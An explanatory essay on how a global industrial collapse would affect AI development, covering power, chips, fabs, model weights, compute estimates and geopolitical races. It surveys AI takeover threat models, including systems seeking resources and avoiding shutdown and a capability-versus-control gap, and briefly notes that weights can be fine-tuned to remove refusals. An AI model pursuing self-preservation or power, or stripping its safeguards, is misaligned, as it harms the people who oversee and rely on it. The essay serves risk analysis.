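# How a global industrial collapse would change the course and risks of AI development

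## What is a global industrial collapse, and why would it matter for AI?

A global industrial collapse is the loss, across most of the world, of the electricity, manufacturing and transport that modern production depends on, with many people still alive. It has never happened. Researchers who study extreme disasters put it in a separate category from events that block sunlight, such as nuclear winter. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how different regions would fare in global disasters, calls it "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" and identifies a prolonged blackout as the most likely cause, since almost all infrastructure and industry runs on electricity.

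A global industrial collapse would matter for AI because companies train AI systems in data centers, on chips from a small number of factories, and both need large amounts of steady power. If grids, chip factories and data centers failed worldwide, AI development would stop or shrink. Many researchers think that AI, if it keeps improving, could destroy humanity or take control away from it. A collapse might end that danger, or only delay it until somebody rebuilt the technology.

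### What would fail, and what might not

A blackout can grow into a collapse because the parts of an industrial economy depend on one another. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) describe how this might happen in a severe pandemic. In their scenario, illness and fear keep power workers at home, and small blackouts accumulate over some weeks because nobody repairs storm damage. The mismatch between supply and demand on the grid grows until power stations shut down automatically, and too few staff remain to restart them. Phones, water utilities and oil and gas extraction then fail, as do deliveries of the spare parts needed to repair the grid. Some of these failures happen within a day and others over months.

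Hunger would cause a large share of the deaths. The same authors estimate that the world's stored food would last a few months. ALLFED (the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group that Denkenberger co-founded) estimates in *How catastrophes impact access to food* that a total loss of industrial output could cut staple food production by up to 48%, because farms would lack fertilizer and other inputs. That figure excludes food that is grown but never reaches people, and deaths could run into the billions.

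Losing industry is different from losing government and cities. Denkenberger and colleagues use "anthropological civilization" to mean roughly cities, or cooperation outside the clan. They think people could maintain it with animal power, sailing ships and shortwave radio if somebody had planned for the loss of industry. Without planning, they expect hungry people to leave the cities and societies to split into smaller and smaller groups. Civilizational collapse is a broader term. The EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* defines it as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the entire world and for an extended period.

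A collapse from which civilization never recovers is a more extreme outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord counts it as one of three main types of existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but could do so indirectly if civilization remained collapsed long enough to face a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid impact while too weak to cope.

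### The proposed causes

Five possible causes come up often: an extreme solar storm, the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons that explode high in the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack on power grids, a pandemic severe enough to empty workplaces, and a large nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues mention a sixth possibility, that people might cut the world's electricity on purpose to stop an AI that had escaped control.

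The evidence for these is uneven. Solar storms can bring down a grid. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) describes how Quebec's grid failed in March 1989, when a storm of only moderate size set off seven separate faults within 57 seconds. It also cites a US National Academy of Sciences workshop, which warned that a severe storm would cause unprecedented damage and long blackouts. More recent modelling is less alarming. In *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, Rivers and Gajewski (2024) estimated that overheated high-voltage transformers would leave about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months to years after a 1-in-10,000-year storm, assuming a third of transformer capacity is spare. That would be a regional disaster, nowhere near a global collapse, though the model covers only overheating, not other ways a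 grid can fail. ALLFED now describes storms like the Carrington Event of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines, as unlikely to cause global infrastructure loss directly.

Nuclear war looks more serious, but the modelled damage here too falls short of a global collapse. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger modelled a war between the United States and Russia, in a study that ALLFED summarizes in its review of 2025. The war could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure, and broken supply chains could then reduce global industrial output by 25%. That would be a terrible slump, but most industry would still be running. A global collapse would probably take several blows at once, such as electromagnetic pulses over many regions, or a war and a pandemic together. Estimates of the yearly chance of a global collapse differ widely.

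The cause of a collapse matters for AI because it determines which people and equipment remain. An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics almost instantly but, as *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* points out, does no immediate harm to people. Engineers would still be available at first, but many of their machines might not work. Repair would be slow because manufacturers often build large transformers to order and need 12 to 24 months for one, even when the rest of the economy is running. A solar storm mainly affects the grid, so much of the computing equipment could be intact but without power. The same is true of many cyberattacks. A pandemic leaves the machines intact but removes people who know how to run them, while a nuclear war would cause losses of both.

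### Three lengths of interruption

How long the loss lasts matters at least as much as what caused it. Three cases are worth keeping apart:

- **Short interruption:** up to about ten years, with engineers and institutions surviving.
- **Decades-long loss:** one to three generations.
- **Centuries-long loss:** a century or more, with much knowledge gone.

The boundaries are based on human lifetimes. After a short interruption, the people who restart AI development are largely those who worked on it before. After several decades, most of them are dead or old, and any knowledge they did not teach or write down is lost. After centuries, people building AI have only the knowledge that survives in print, ruins and tradition.

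Recovery here means regaining the technical level needed to build advanced AI, which is much harder than restoring farms, towns or even electric light. The "second attempt" is the development of advanced AI by a civilization that has recovered.

### Why people fear advanced AI

Advanced AI is AI that matches or beats human experts at nearly all tasks. Much of the literature uses an older term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for roughly the same thing. Developers would create it through training, in which a computer program adjusts billions of stored numbers until the system performs well on its training tasks. These numbers, called model weights, are the finished product, and anyone with a copy and suitable machines can run it. Training and running a model both require compute, or calculating capacity. The chips that supply compute are made in chip fabs, which are among the most intricate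 factories in existence. AI development also depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same ability with less compute, and on tacit knowledge, the skill that practitioners have but never wrote down.

Such systems could be dangerous without being conscious or hating anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the usual reasoning. A capable system picks actions that improve its chances of completing its task, and for a great many tasks it helps to have more resources and to stay switched on. If the task differs even slightly from what its makers intended, the system may work against them simply by being good at it. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. The most feared outcome is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. People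 can also do great damage with a system that works exactly as designed.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand and yields no probabilities, but it is useful for thinking about a collapse. A collapse would certainly lower C_AI, but its effect on C_control is much less obvious. If the world regained C_AI faster than C_control, the gap between them could become wider than it was before the collapse.

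*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the "decisive" picture of AI catastrophe, a sudden seizure of power, with an "accumulative" one, in which harms from AI slowly weaken economies and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. If the accumulative picture is right, an industrial collapse could be how an AI catastrophe happens.

By December 2026, the strongest AI systems worked as agents, carrying out long tasks alone or in large teams, and often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had solved famous open problems in mathematics, wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, and did a growing share of those companies' research. They still failed at much of the paid work that human professionals do, so advanced AI in the sense above had not arrived, but it was not a distant prospect. Methods for aligning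 and monitoring these systems remained imperfect.

### Who has asked the question

*Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a short forum post that drew no comments, gives the simplest statement of the question. It describes a scenario in which engineered diseases bring down civilization this decade without killing everyone, and AI regresses for many decades. It asks whether the collapse averted "a far greater catastrophe" from unaligned AI or delayed it by "a century or so". It also raises the worry that the survivors might solve alignment and then use it to serve values quite unlike ours.

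Brian Tomasik (2013) had already addressed part of this question in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He argued that disasters make war more likely and that war leads to reckless development of technology. His main evidence was that one country after another developed nuclear weapons because of a conflict with a rival. A world shaken by catastrophe might race to build AI in the same way. Tomasik acknowledged that a slower economy could leave "more time for reflection" on the risks, but slower growth also means less prosperity and fewer people free to reflect, and he called the net effect very unclear. He also held that nobody should support catastrophes, even if they turned out to be beneficial on balance.

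Nick Beckstead (2015), in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, considered the question in relation to the priorities of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He disagreed with some of those who care most about the far future, who held that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction with its prospects more or less unchanged. AI was one of his reasons. He thought misaligned superintelligence would be considerably more likely if the people building it were "less capable and thoughtful scientists in a violence-prone world", working under an authoritarian regime. He also considered that a catastrophe might set back industry more than science and social progress, so that humanity would be more mature by the time it developed advanced AI. He judged this the weaker consideration, but admitted that the judgment would be hard to justify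 formally.

A reader, Soeren Mindermann, objected in the comments that the extra time might improve people and institutions. Beckstead replied that he saw no clear reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress. I think the hopeful case depends on whether it would.

Denkenberger and colleagues later added an opposing consideration. A catastrophe might leave people with worse values, which advanced AI might then lock in. Lock-in means that a set of values or rulers becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. But losing industry would also significantly delay advanced AI, so the bad values might fade before anyone could entrench them. More recent discussion also considers a collapse after advanced AI already exists, which could force a civilization that had survived the danger once to face it again.

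The literature is still small. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* offers a likely reason: longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, have mostly focused on reducing extinction risk in the short term.

### The possible answers

A collapse could end the danger from advanced AI, but only if humanity never regained the ability to build it, or regained it and every later generation chose not to use it. Permanently losing that ability would probably mean losing much else, and could well be an existential catastrophe itself.

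A collapse could instead postpone the risk from AI and leave it otherwise much the same. People would naturally expect this if they see AI as a transition risk, a danger faced once, during a change, no matter how late the change comes. Nuclear war, by contrast, is a state risk, which grows with the time spent exposed to it, so a decade without nuclear weapons removes a decade's worth of danger. A pause in AI progress would reduce a transition risk only if somebody used the time to prepare.

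The delay could also change the level of risk. The second attempt at developing AI could carry a higher chance of AI takeover, or of bad values becoming locked in, than the attempt that the collapse cut short. Beckstead's violent and authoritarian world is the standard example. The chance could instead be lower, perhaps because the survivors are more cautious or because safety research got further ahead.

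The answer may differ across the three lengths of interruption. Many of the same people would resume AI development after a few years, probably with the same rivalries, whereas people building AI several centuries later might not know that anyone had tried before.

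## Which parts of AI development would stop, and which would survive?

Chip factories would stop within hours or days of a global industrial collapse, and training large new models would stop within about a week. Running existing models takes much less equipment, and people could probably keep doing it on a small scale for years.

AI development has eight main inputs: electricity, data centers with their cooling, working chips, new chips, spare parts, model weights, published methods and skilled people. The table gives a plausible course for each across most of the world, assuming industry does not come back. The entries for a week and a year follow fairly directly from how the equipment works, but those for fifty years are guesses.

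| Input | After a week | After a year | After ten years | After fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grids down, most backup fuel gone | Local supply near some dams, wind farms and solar farms | Fewer plants, running on scavenged parts | Only what people can repair or build themselves |
| Data centers and cooling | Mostly intact but dark | Leaks, damp and looting start to do harm | Most need a full refit | Empty shells |
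| Working chips | Nearly all intact, unless a pulse or bombs hit them | Much the same, if dry | Many stored chips still work; over half of the heavily used ones have failed | Very few |
| New chips | None | None | None fit for AI | None, unless somebody has rebuilt the factories |
| Spare parts | Warehouse stocks | Stocks and dismantled machines | Mainly dismantled machines | Almost none |
| Model weights | Intact | Intact on most drives | Gone from many unpowered drives | Only where people kept copying them |
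| Published methods | Intact, though mostly offline | Print and private copies | Print and fewer private copies | Print |
| Skilled people | Alive but away from work | Many dead or busy finding food | Alive in smaller numbers, out of practice | Nearly all dead |

### Electricity and cooling

A data center typically has batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that can run for one to several days before they need more fuel. Some newer AI sites generate their own power, usually from natural gas, because companies could not get grid connections fast enough, as Ostrovsky explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* gives the example of Colossus, a supercomputer in Memphis that used 280 megawatts in mid-2025 and relied on mobile generators because the local grid was too weak. A site like that could keep running if only the grid failed.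 In a global collapse, it would probably lose its gas supply too and shut down a little later than its neighbors.

The total electricity supply left in the world would not be the main obstacle to running AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Hydroelectric dams, which need no fuel, generate an average of about 500 gigawatts worldwide, so 6% of their output would be enough if the dams kept running and somebody could get the power to the chips.

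Even if a dam survived, getting its electricity to a data center could be hard. Data centers use only around 1.5% of the world's electricity, but Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) stresses how concentrated that demand is. Of the 96 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, 14 are in Texas, which has very little hydropower. Moving electricity from a distant dam takes long transmission lines and large transformers. In a severe solar storm, the disturbed magnetic field creates currents in the long lines, and these currents overheat the transformers. A dam with a data center next door wouldn't need those lines to supply it, so it might still be able to power it after such a storm. An electromagnetic pulse, however, might destroy the dam's control electronics even if the turbines were undamaged.

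Ostrovsky notes that less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the chips, and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest. In modern sites, liquid flows through metal plates against the hardware, absorbs heat and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. If the pumps stop, the chips switch themselves off before they burn, so a sudden blackout does little harm. Years of neglect do more damage, because nobody tests the coolant, the narrow channels corrode or clog, and damp gets into the racks. Survivors could probably improvise cruder cooling with fans, cold air or river water if they ran fewer chips at lower speed.

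### The chips that already exist

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the total sold through 2025 is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, coincidentally close to the number of chips. Epoch AI more recently estimated that compute capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, which would bring the world total to around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

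Growth this fast means most of the stock is new. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of the world's AI computing power would come from chips shipped within the previous two years, even if no chip ever wore out. A collapse in the late 2020s would therefore leave behind a huge amount of nearly new hardware.

AI hardware generally lasts for several years, according to Epoch AI, which says the exact figures are controversial. The median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, but that reflects when companies switch to newer chips, which do more work per dollar and per watt, rather than how long the old ones last. After a collapse there would be no newer chips, so an old one would stay useful for as long as it worked.

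*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) provides the best public measurement of failures in a large training run. It reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' attached memory caused another 72. If each of these 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips per year. At that rate, 39% of the chips would still work after ten years and fewer than 1% after fifty.

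The 9% figure is a rough guide at best. It overstates permanent losses, since many chips work again after a reset. But Meta's machines were new, well cooled and on steady power, and a survivor's machines would have none of these advantages. Chips stored unused in a dry place should last considerably longer than chips under load, although the capacitors on their boards dry out and the solder joints crack.

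A chip is also useless without a server, and servers need power supplies, fans, pumps, drives and network parts. With the factories gone, operators would have to take these parts from other machines, and there are so many machines that this could go on for a long time. But swapping parts works best between identical models, and the stock is mixed. Nvidia made about half of the chips sold, while Google's and Amazon's chips fit only their own systems. Some equipment also depends on software licenses that have to be renewed over the internet.

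The cause of the collapse matters most for the survival of chips. A solar storm or a pandemic would leave them intact, and a nuclear war would destroy only some of them. Nobody can say with much confidence what fraction would survive an electromagnetic pulse, because steel buildings and metal cabinets block part of it but long power and network cables carry surges inside. Unplugged spares in a warehouse would be the most likely to survive.

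### Why chip production would be the hardest thing to keep

Making new AI chips takes a long chain of specialists who must all be working at the same time, so stockpiling, repair and salvage cannot replace production, as they can for a while with almost everything else on the list.

*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the first stages of chip production. Firms with tens of thousands of employees take a year or longer to design a leading AI chip. Other companies grow silicon in furnaces, slice it into wafers typically 300 millimeters across, and polish, clean and inspect them. The wafers have to be extremely pure and smooth because small flaws ruin chips.

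Only a few companies carry out the later steps. According to Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, although it is also investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. A war over Taiwan could therefore cut off most of the supply without any wider collapse. The finest circuit patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the special high-speed memory that AI chips use, and this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, even though the world economy was working.

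Fabs also need uninterrupted power. A wafer spends months moving through hundreds of steps, in rooms where fans and filters must run constantly to keep out dust. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut hit the flash memory factories at Yokkaichi in Japan. Western Digital, which shared the factories, said it would lose about six exabytes of output, enough storage for several million ordinary computers, even though the factories were in a rich country and had suppliers on call. After a year without power, a fab would need its machines cleaned, recalibrated and partly replaced, and the engineers who know how to do this often work for equipment makers on other continents.

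A helium shortage in 2026 tested how chipmakers cope with losing a single material. They use helium for cooling, leak detection and precision manufacturing, and Qatar produces nearly a third of the world's supply. On February 28, Iranian drones and missiles hit Qatar's Ras Laffan industrial complex. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that the strikes knocked out one of only two plants in the world that can produce semiconductor-grade helium. Three weeks later, Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, expected the effects of shortages to appear within a few weeks. By March 26, the disruption had already affected some production in the technology supply chain, according to industry executives quoted in Reuters' *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (2026).

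Stockpiling helium is a poor defense because it leaks. The market research firm IDTechEx cites a leakage rate of about 1% per day from storage containers. At that rate, half of a stockpile would be gone in ten weeks and 97% within a year. Several other fab supplies also expire quickly, including the light-sensitive chemicals that carry the circuit pattern, which typically keep for months.

The AI industry nevertheless got through the helium shock. Epoch AI found that the total computing capacity of the Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Chip companies can pay more for helium than most buyers, and producers outside the Gulf were still running. The episode is therefore little evidence that losing a single supplier would stop AI chip production. But it does show how quickly disruption spreads from a gas plant to a chip factory, even with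 ships, banks and rival suppliers to limit the damage, and those would also fail in a global collapse.

Fabs that make older, simpler chips for cars and appliances would be easier to restart, since they do not need extreme ultraviolet machines. They would still need pure wafers, clean gases and steady power, and their products could not replace an H100.

### Model weights, published methods and people

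Model weights are small compared with the machines that produce them. A model with a trillion parameters, or stored numbers, takes up about one terabyte at eight bits per number, which fits on a single ordinary drive. Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, and a great many copies already exist in many countries, so some would survive almost any catastrophe that left people alive.

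The best closed models are more likely to be lost. Companies keep them in a limited number of data centers and guard them closely, often with encryption. An encrypted file is unusable if the keys were on a server that no longer works. Most causes of collapse would not damage the files at first, but a cyberattack could, because the attackers might erase or corrupt data on purpose.

The drives that store model weights then decay. Solid-state drives hold data as electric charge, which leaks away without power, and consumer models may start to lose data after a few years. Hard drives keep their magnetic patterns for longer, but their moving parts seize up. Anyone with a few working computers can get around this by copying the files to a fresh drive every few years, so the weights would last about as long as the supply of drives. Using the weights also requires a compatible operating system, drivers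 for the particular chip, and the program that runs the model. Without this software, even a competent engineer might be unable to run the model ten years later.

Published methods are much harder to destroy. The central ideas behind language models appear in textbooks and in papers on countless laptops, and many thousands of people could explain them from memory. The papers tend to leave out practical details, such as how to choose and clean the training data, which settings work at large scale, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Companies keep much of this secret, and some of it is tacit knowledge. Long-term archives might preserve published research for centuries, but they would not contain these missing details.

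That missing part is in people's heads, and nearly all of these people would be alive in the first week, except after a nuclear war or a pandemic. Over the following year, the main threat would be hunger, which would reach AI researchers early because they mostly live in large cities that depend on deliveries. It would be hardly better for chip engineers, many of whom work in Taiwan, which imports about two-thirds of its calories and nearly all of its fuel.

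The number of people needed varies with the task. One hobbyist can run an open-weight model, while training a frontier model takes hundreds of specialists. Making the chips takes tens of thousands of people at many companies, each of whom knows a small part of the process. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists "talent and know-how" as a separate requirement, alongside equipment, materials and the explicit knowledge that a rival could license, reverse-engineer or steal. If a collapse killed half of the world's technical workers at random, plenty of people could still run a model, but some steps in making a chip might have no complete team left anywhere.

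### What one surviving dam could do

Suppose a hydroelectric plant with a steady output of 100 megawatts survives, along with a nearby data center. How much AI could the plant support?

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI reckons that a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, once servers, networking and cooling are included, which gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Colossus provides a check: its 280 megawatts, divided among about 200,000 H100-equivalents, also comes to 1.4 kilowatts. So the plant could feed

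100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips,

or 70,000 in round numbers. (Epoch AI's estimate of world power demand uses a multiplier of 2.5 instead of 2, which would lower the figure to about 57,000.)

In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second at most. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the yearly total is

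70,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 8.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ operations. In theory, the dam could power one of those in six weeks. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is one of the largest runs with a public estimate. Published estimates are near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a run of that size would take about seven months. Companies have probably done larger runs since without disclosing their size.

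This calculation assumes 100 megawatts all year round, but hydroelectric plants worldwide average only around 40% of their maximum output, because rivers run low and machines need maintenance. A plant rated at 100 megawatts would therefore support about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The calculation also covers only the final training run, which took less than a quarter of research and development compute at the companies for which Epoch AI has estimates. Experiments and failed attempts used most of the rest. Survivors following a known method could skip many of the experiments, but would probably still have failed attempts.

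Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4, and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 70,000 chips would give the dam's owners about two-thirds of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023 and 4% of what it had at the end of 2025.

The practical obstacles are greater than the arithmetical ones, because the chips have to be in one place, on a fast network, and close to the dam. Google's data center at The Dalles in Oregon is near a large dam on the Columbia River and had capacity equal to 110,000 H100s in April 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. But most dams have no comparable data center nearby, and moving tens of thousands of servers across a country without fuel or spare parts would be very difficult.

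Hardware would then start to fail. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 70,000 would have one about every 43 minutes. Software can restart a run from a saved copy, and Meta's did so with very little human help, but Meta could also order replacement parts. At the 9% annual failure rate, the operators would lose about 6,300 chips in the first year, or 17 a day. They would also lose pumps, power supplies and network switches, for which they might have no substitutes. They would need electricians, network engineers and people who had trained large models before, as well as food for all of them.

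Other people would want the electricity too. At the average American household's consumption, 100 megawatts supplies about 83,000 homes, but hungry people could put it to more valuable use making fertilizer. Factories can use electricity to split water for hydrogen and turn the hydrogen into ammonia, as Norwegian plants did with hydropower for much of the twentieth century. This takes around 10 megawatt-hours per tonne, so a year of the dam's output could yield almost 90,000 tonnes of ammonia, enough to fertilize something like 700,000 hectares of crops. Building the ammonia plant would be difficult, but probably less so than keeping a giant computer running.

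Only a government that still kept order, supplied food and ran transport over a wide area could realistically choose to carry out an AI training run, and its territory would have escaped the worst of the collapse.

### AI on ordinary computers

Some AI could stay in use on much smaller machines. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in four bits, which lowers its quality slightly. A model with 20 billion parameters then takes up 10 gigabytes and can run, slowly, on a good laptop. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a four-bit model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open-weight models. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the server needs about 11 kilowatts, which a diesel generator or a turbine in a good-sized stream can supply.

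A solar panel would be enough to run a chatbot on a laptop. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. Home equipment is less efficient, so suppose it uses ten times as much. A 100-watt panel with four hours of good sun a day would still power more than 60 answers daily. People could ask how to repair a pump, treat an infected wound or make soap, and could use the chatbot to translate foreign manuals. The answers would sometimes be wrong, which is dangerous when there is no doctor or library to check them against. Many of the laptops would stop working within ten years, and nearly all within fifty.

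Some research could also continue. Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* includes two projects from 2026, a method by Yuan and colleagues for training models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single chip and a hobbyist's 25,000-parameter model that runs on a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s. Fitting a large model onto one chip solves the memory problem but doesn't make training faster. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 chip performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations a year. By published estimates of training compute, it could train OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) in about two months, but GPT-3 (2020) would take 25 years.

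## Could an uneven collapse make AI more dangerous?

An uneven collapse could make AI more dangerous, most clearly if several rival governments kept enough compute to continue developing AI and had good reason to fear one another. No disaster would hit every region equally, and most AI hardware is in a few places, so the danger would depend heavily on which regions were damaged.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to another Epoch AI estimate. Most of the world's AI chips would keep running if a disaster wrecked Europe and Asia but spared North America, whereas a disaster centered on North America would remove most of them at once.

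### One power keeps most of the compute

If the United States kept its power grid and food supply while its rivals lost theirs, no other country could compete to build advanced AI. The race would ease, and American developers could slow down without being overtaken.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how much such a lead could be worth. In this model, a leading company working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If its lead is long enough to pause development for a year, and it spends that year on safety research, the risk falls to about 2%. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If safety research is half as productive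 as the model assumes, a one-year delay is too short to keep the danger below roughly 1% a month, whatever the company does. A delay of several years might be long enough, and a collapse could give the surviving power that much time.

The surviving country would not be obliged to use the time that way. Its leaders might not know how badly their rivals had suffered, and they would have urgent uses for AI in guarding borders, food stores and ports. Foreign regulators and independent testers would mostly be gone, and courts and newspapers at home would be weaker. The country's safety researchers would probably still be alive, but the government might move them to emergency work. The main danger may be that a small group of leaders with the only advanced AI in the world could entrench its own rule.

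### Several damaged powers keep some

The United States would have to lose about 86% of its AI compute to fall to China's present level. A nuclear war or electromagnetic pulses over North America might do that. The two countries would then be more evenly matched than they are now, and a closer race leaves less time for safety work.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the same concern as Tomasik, that war drives countries into technological competition, and warns that coordination could become much harder. A more recent forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, argues that if leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, the results could include attacks on fabs and data centers, assassinations, secret crash programs and "little room for safety research". Iran already sent drones to attack Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United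 Arab Emirates during the 2026 war, as Forever Wars recounts in *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets*.

Governments would respond by hiding their data centers from enemies, which would also make the sites hard for inspectors to find. Each project would be short of engineers, so managers would be tempted to reassign safety staff to keep the machines running. The military would probably be the main customer and would want results quickly.

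The same hostility might also slow everyone down. The forum post's author thinks the United States and China could sabotage each other badly enough to delay advanced AI significantly. We can only guess whether the race or the sabotage would matter more, but only one project has to succeed for advanced AI to arrive.

### Only isolated sites keep any

If AI survived only at a few dams and other sites with their own electricity, racing would mostly stop. The operators might not know that other sites existed, and few could train a frontier model.

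They could still run existing models. A local ruler or militia might use them for surveillance, propaganda or planning raids, with no regulator and probably no safety researcher present. Anyone with a model's weights and some skill can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The harm could be terrible, but it would be mostly local and would shrink as the hardware wore out. AI takeover looks much less likely here than in the other two situations, because progress at the frontier would have stopped.

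### The loss of Taiwan's chip factories

Researchers have studied in more detail a smaller case, in which a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan's chip production while most of the world's industry keeps working. This would disrupt AI more than almost any other regional loss of industry.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report estimating that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that world chip output would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The first figure concerns TSMC's technology and the second its volume, which is harder to replace because that would take new fabs, new suppliers and thousands of trained people. While those fabs were being built, Nvidia would have to win capacity at Samsung or Intel and redesign its chips for a different manufacturing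 process.

Losing chips would slow AI directly, and it would also slow the search for better methods if researchers need compute for their experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that they do in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They track the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length. In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute growth slows mildly from about 2028, which in the model delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. Losing Taiwan would be a much bigger shock. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems doing research speed up progress without more compute. This omission matters more now that AI does a growing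 share of the research at leading companies.

Analysts disagree about who would lose most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's AI much more than China's, and could even give China a decisive advantage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think it could leave the two sides about even. They don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, partly because chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. China, meanwhile, is preparing to do without the island. Its regulators are considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign chip factories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

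By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, likewise expects that if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan would recover best and China would struggle. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI traced chips through whole economies, while *Superintelligence Strategy* is about AI chips in particular.

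The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and a war over Taiwan would leave most of those chips where they are. But the two countries' production of new AI chips could quickly become about equal. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so Nvidia would have to lose about 96% of its output to fall to Huawei's level. That could happen for a year or two, because nearly all of Nvidia's leading chips depend on Taiwan. The United States would probably keep its overall lead at first, but whether it kept that lead later would depend on how fast each country built new fabs.

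War spending could offset some of the delay, but money alone would not do much, since it mostly raises prices when chips are scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) points out that chip production was already limiting the growth of AI compute in 2026 and that new capacity takes years to build.

A government could do more by seizing chips that already exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI alone had access to about 8% at the end of that year. If the US government put half of the country's AI compute into one project, that project would have around 36% of the world total, more than four times OpenAI's share. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the gain would equal about 15 months of growth at that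 pace. This one-time gain would offset about three-quarters of a 20-month delay but very little of a 15-year one.

### Would abilities jump when the hardware returned?

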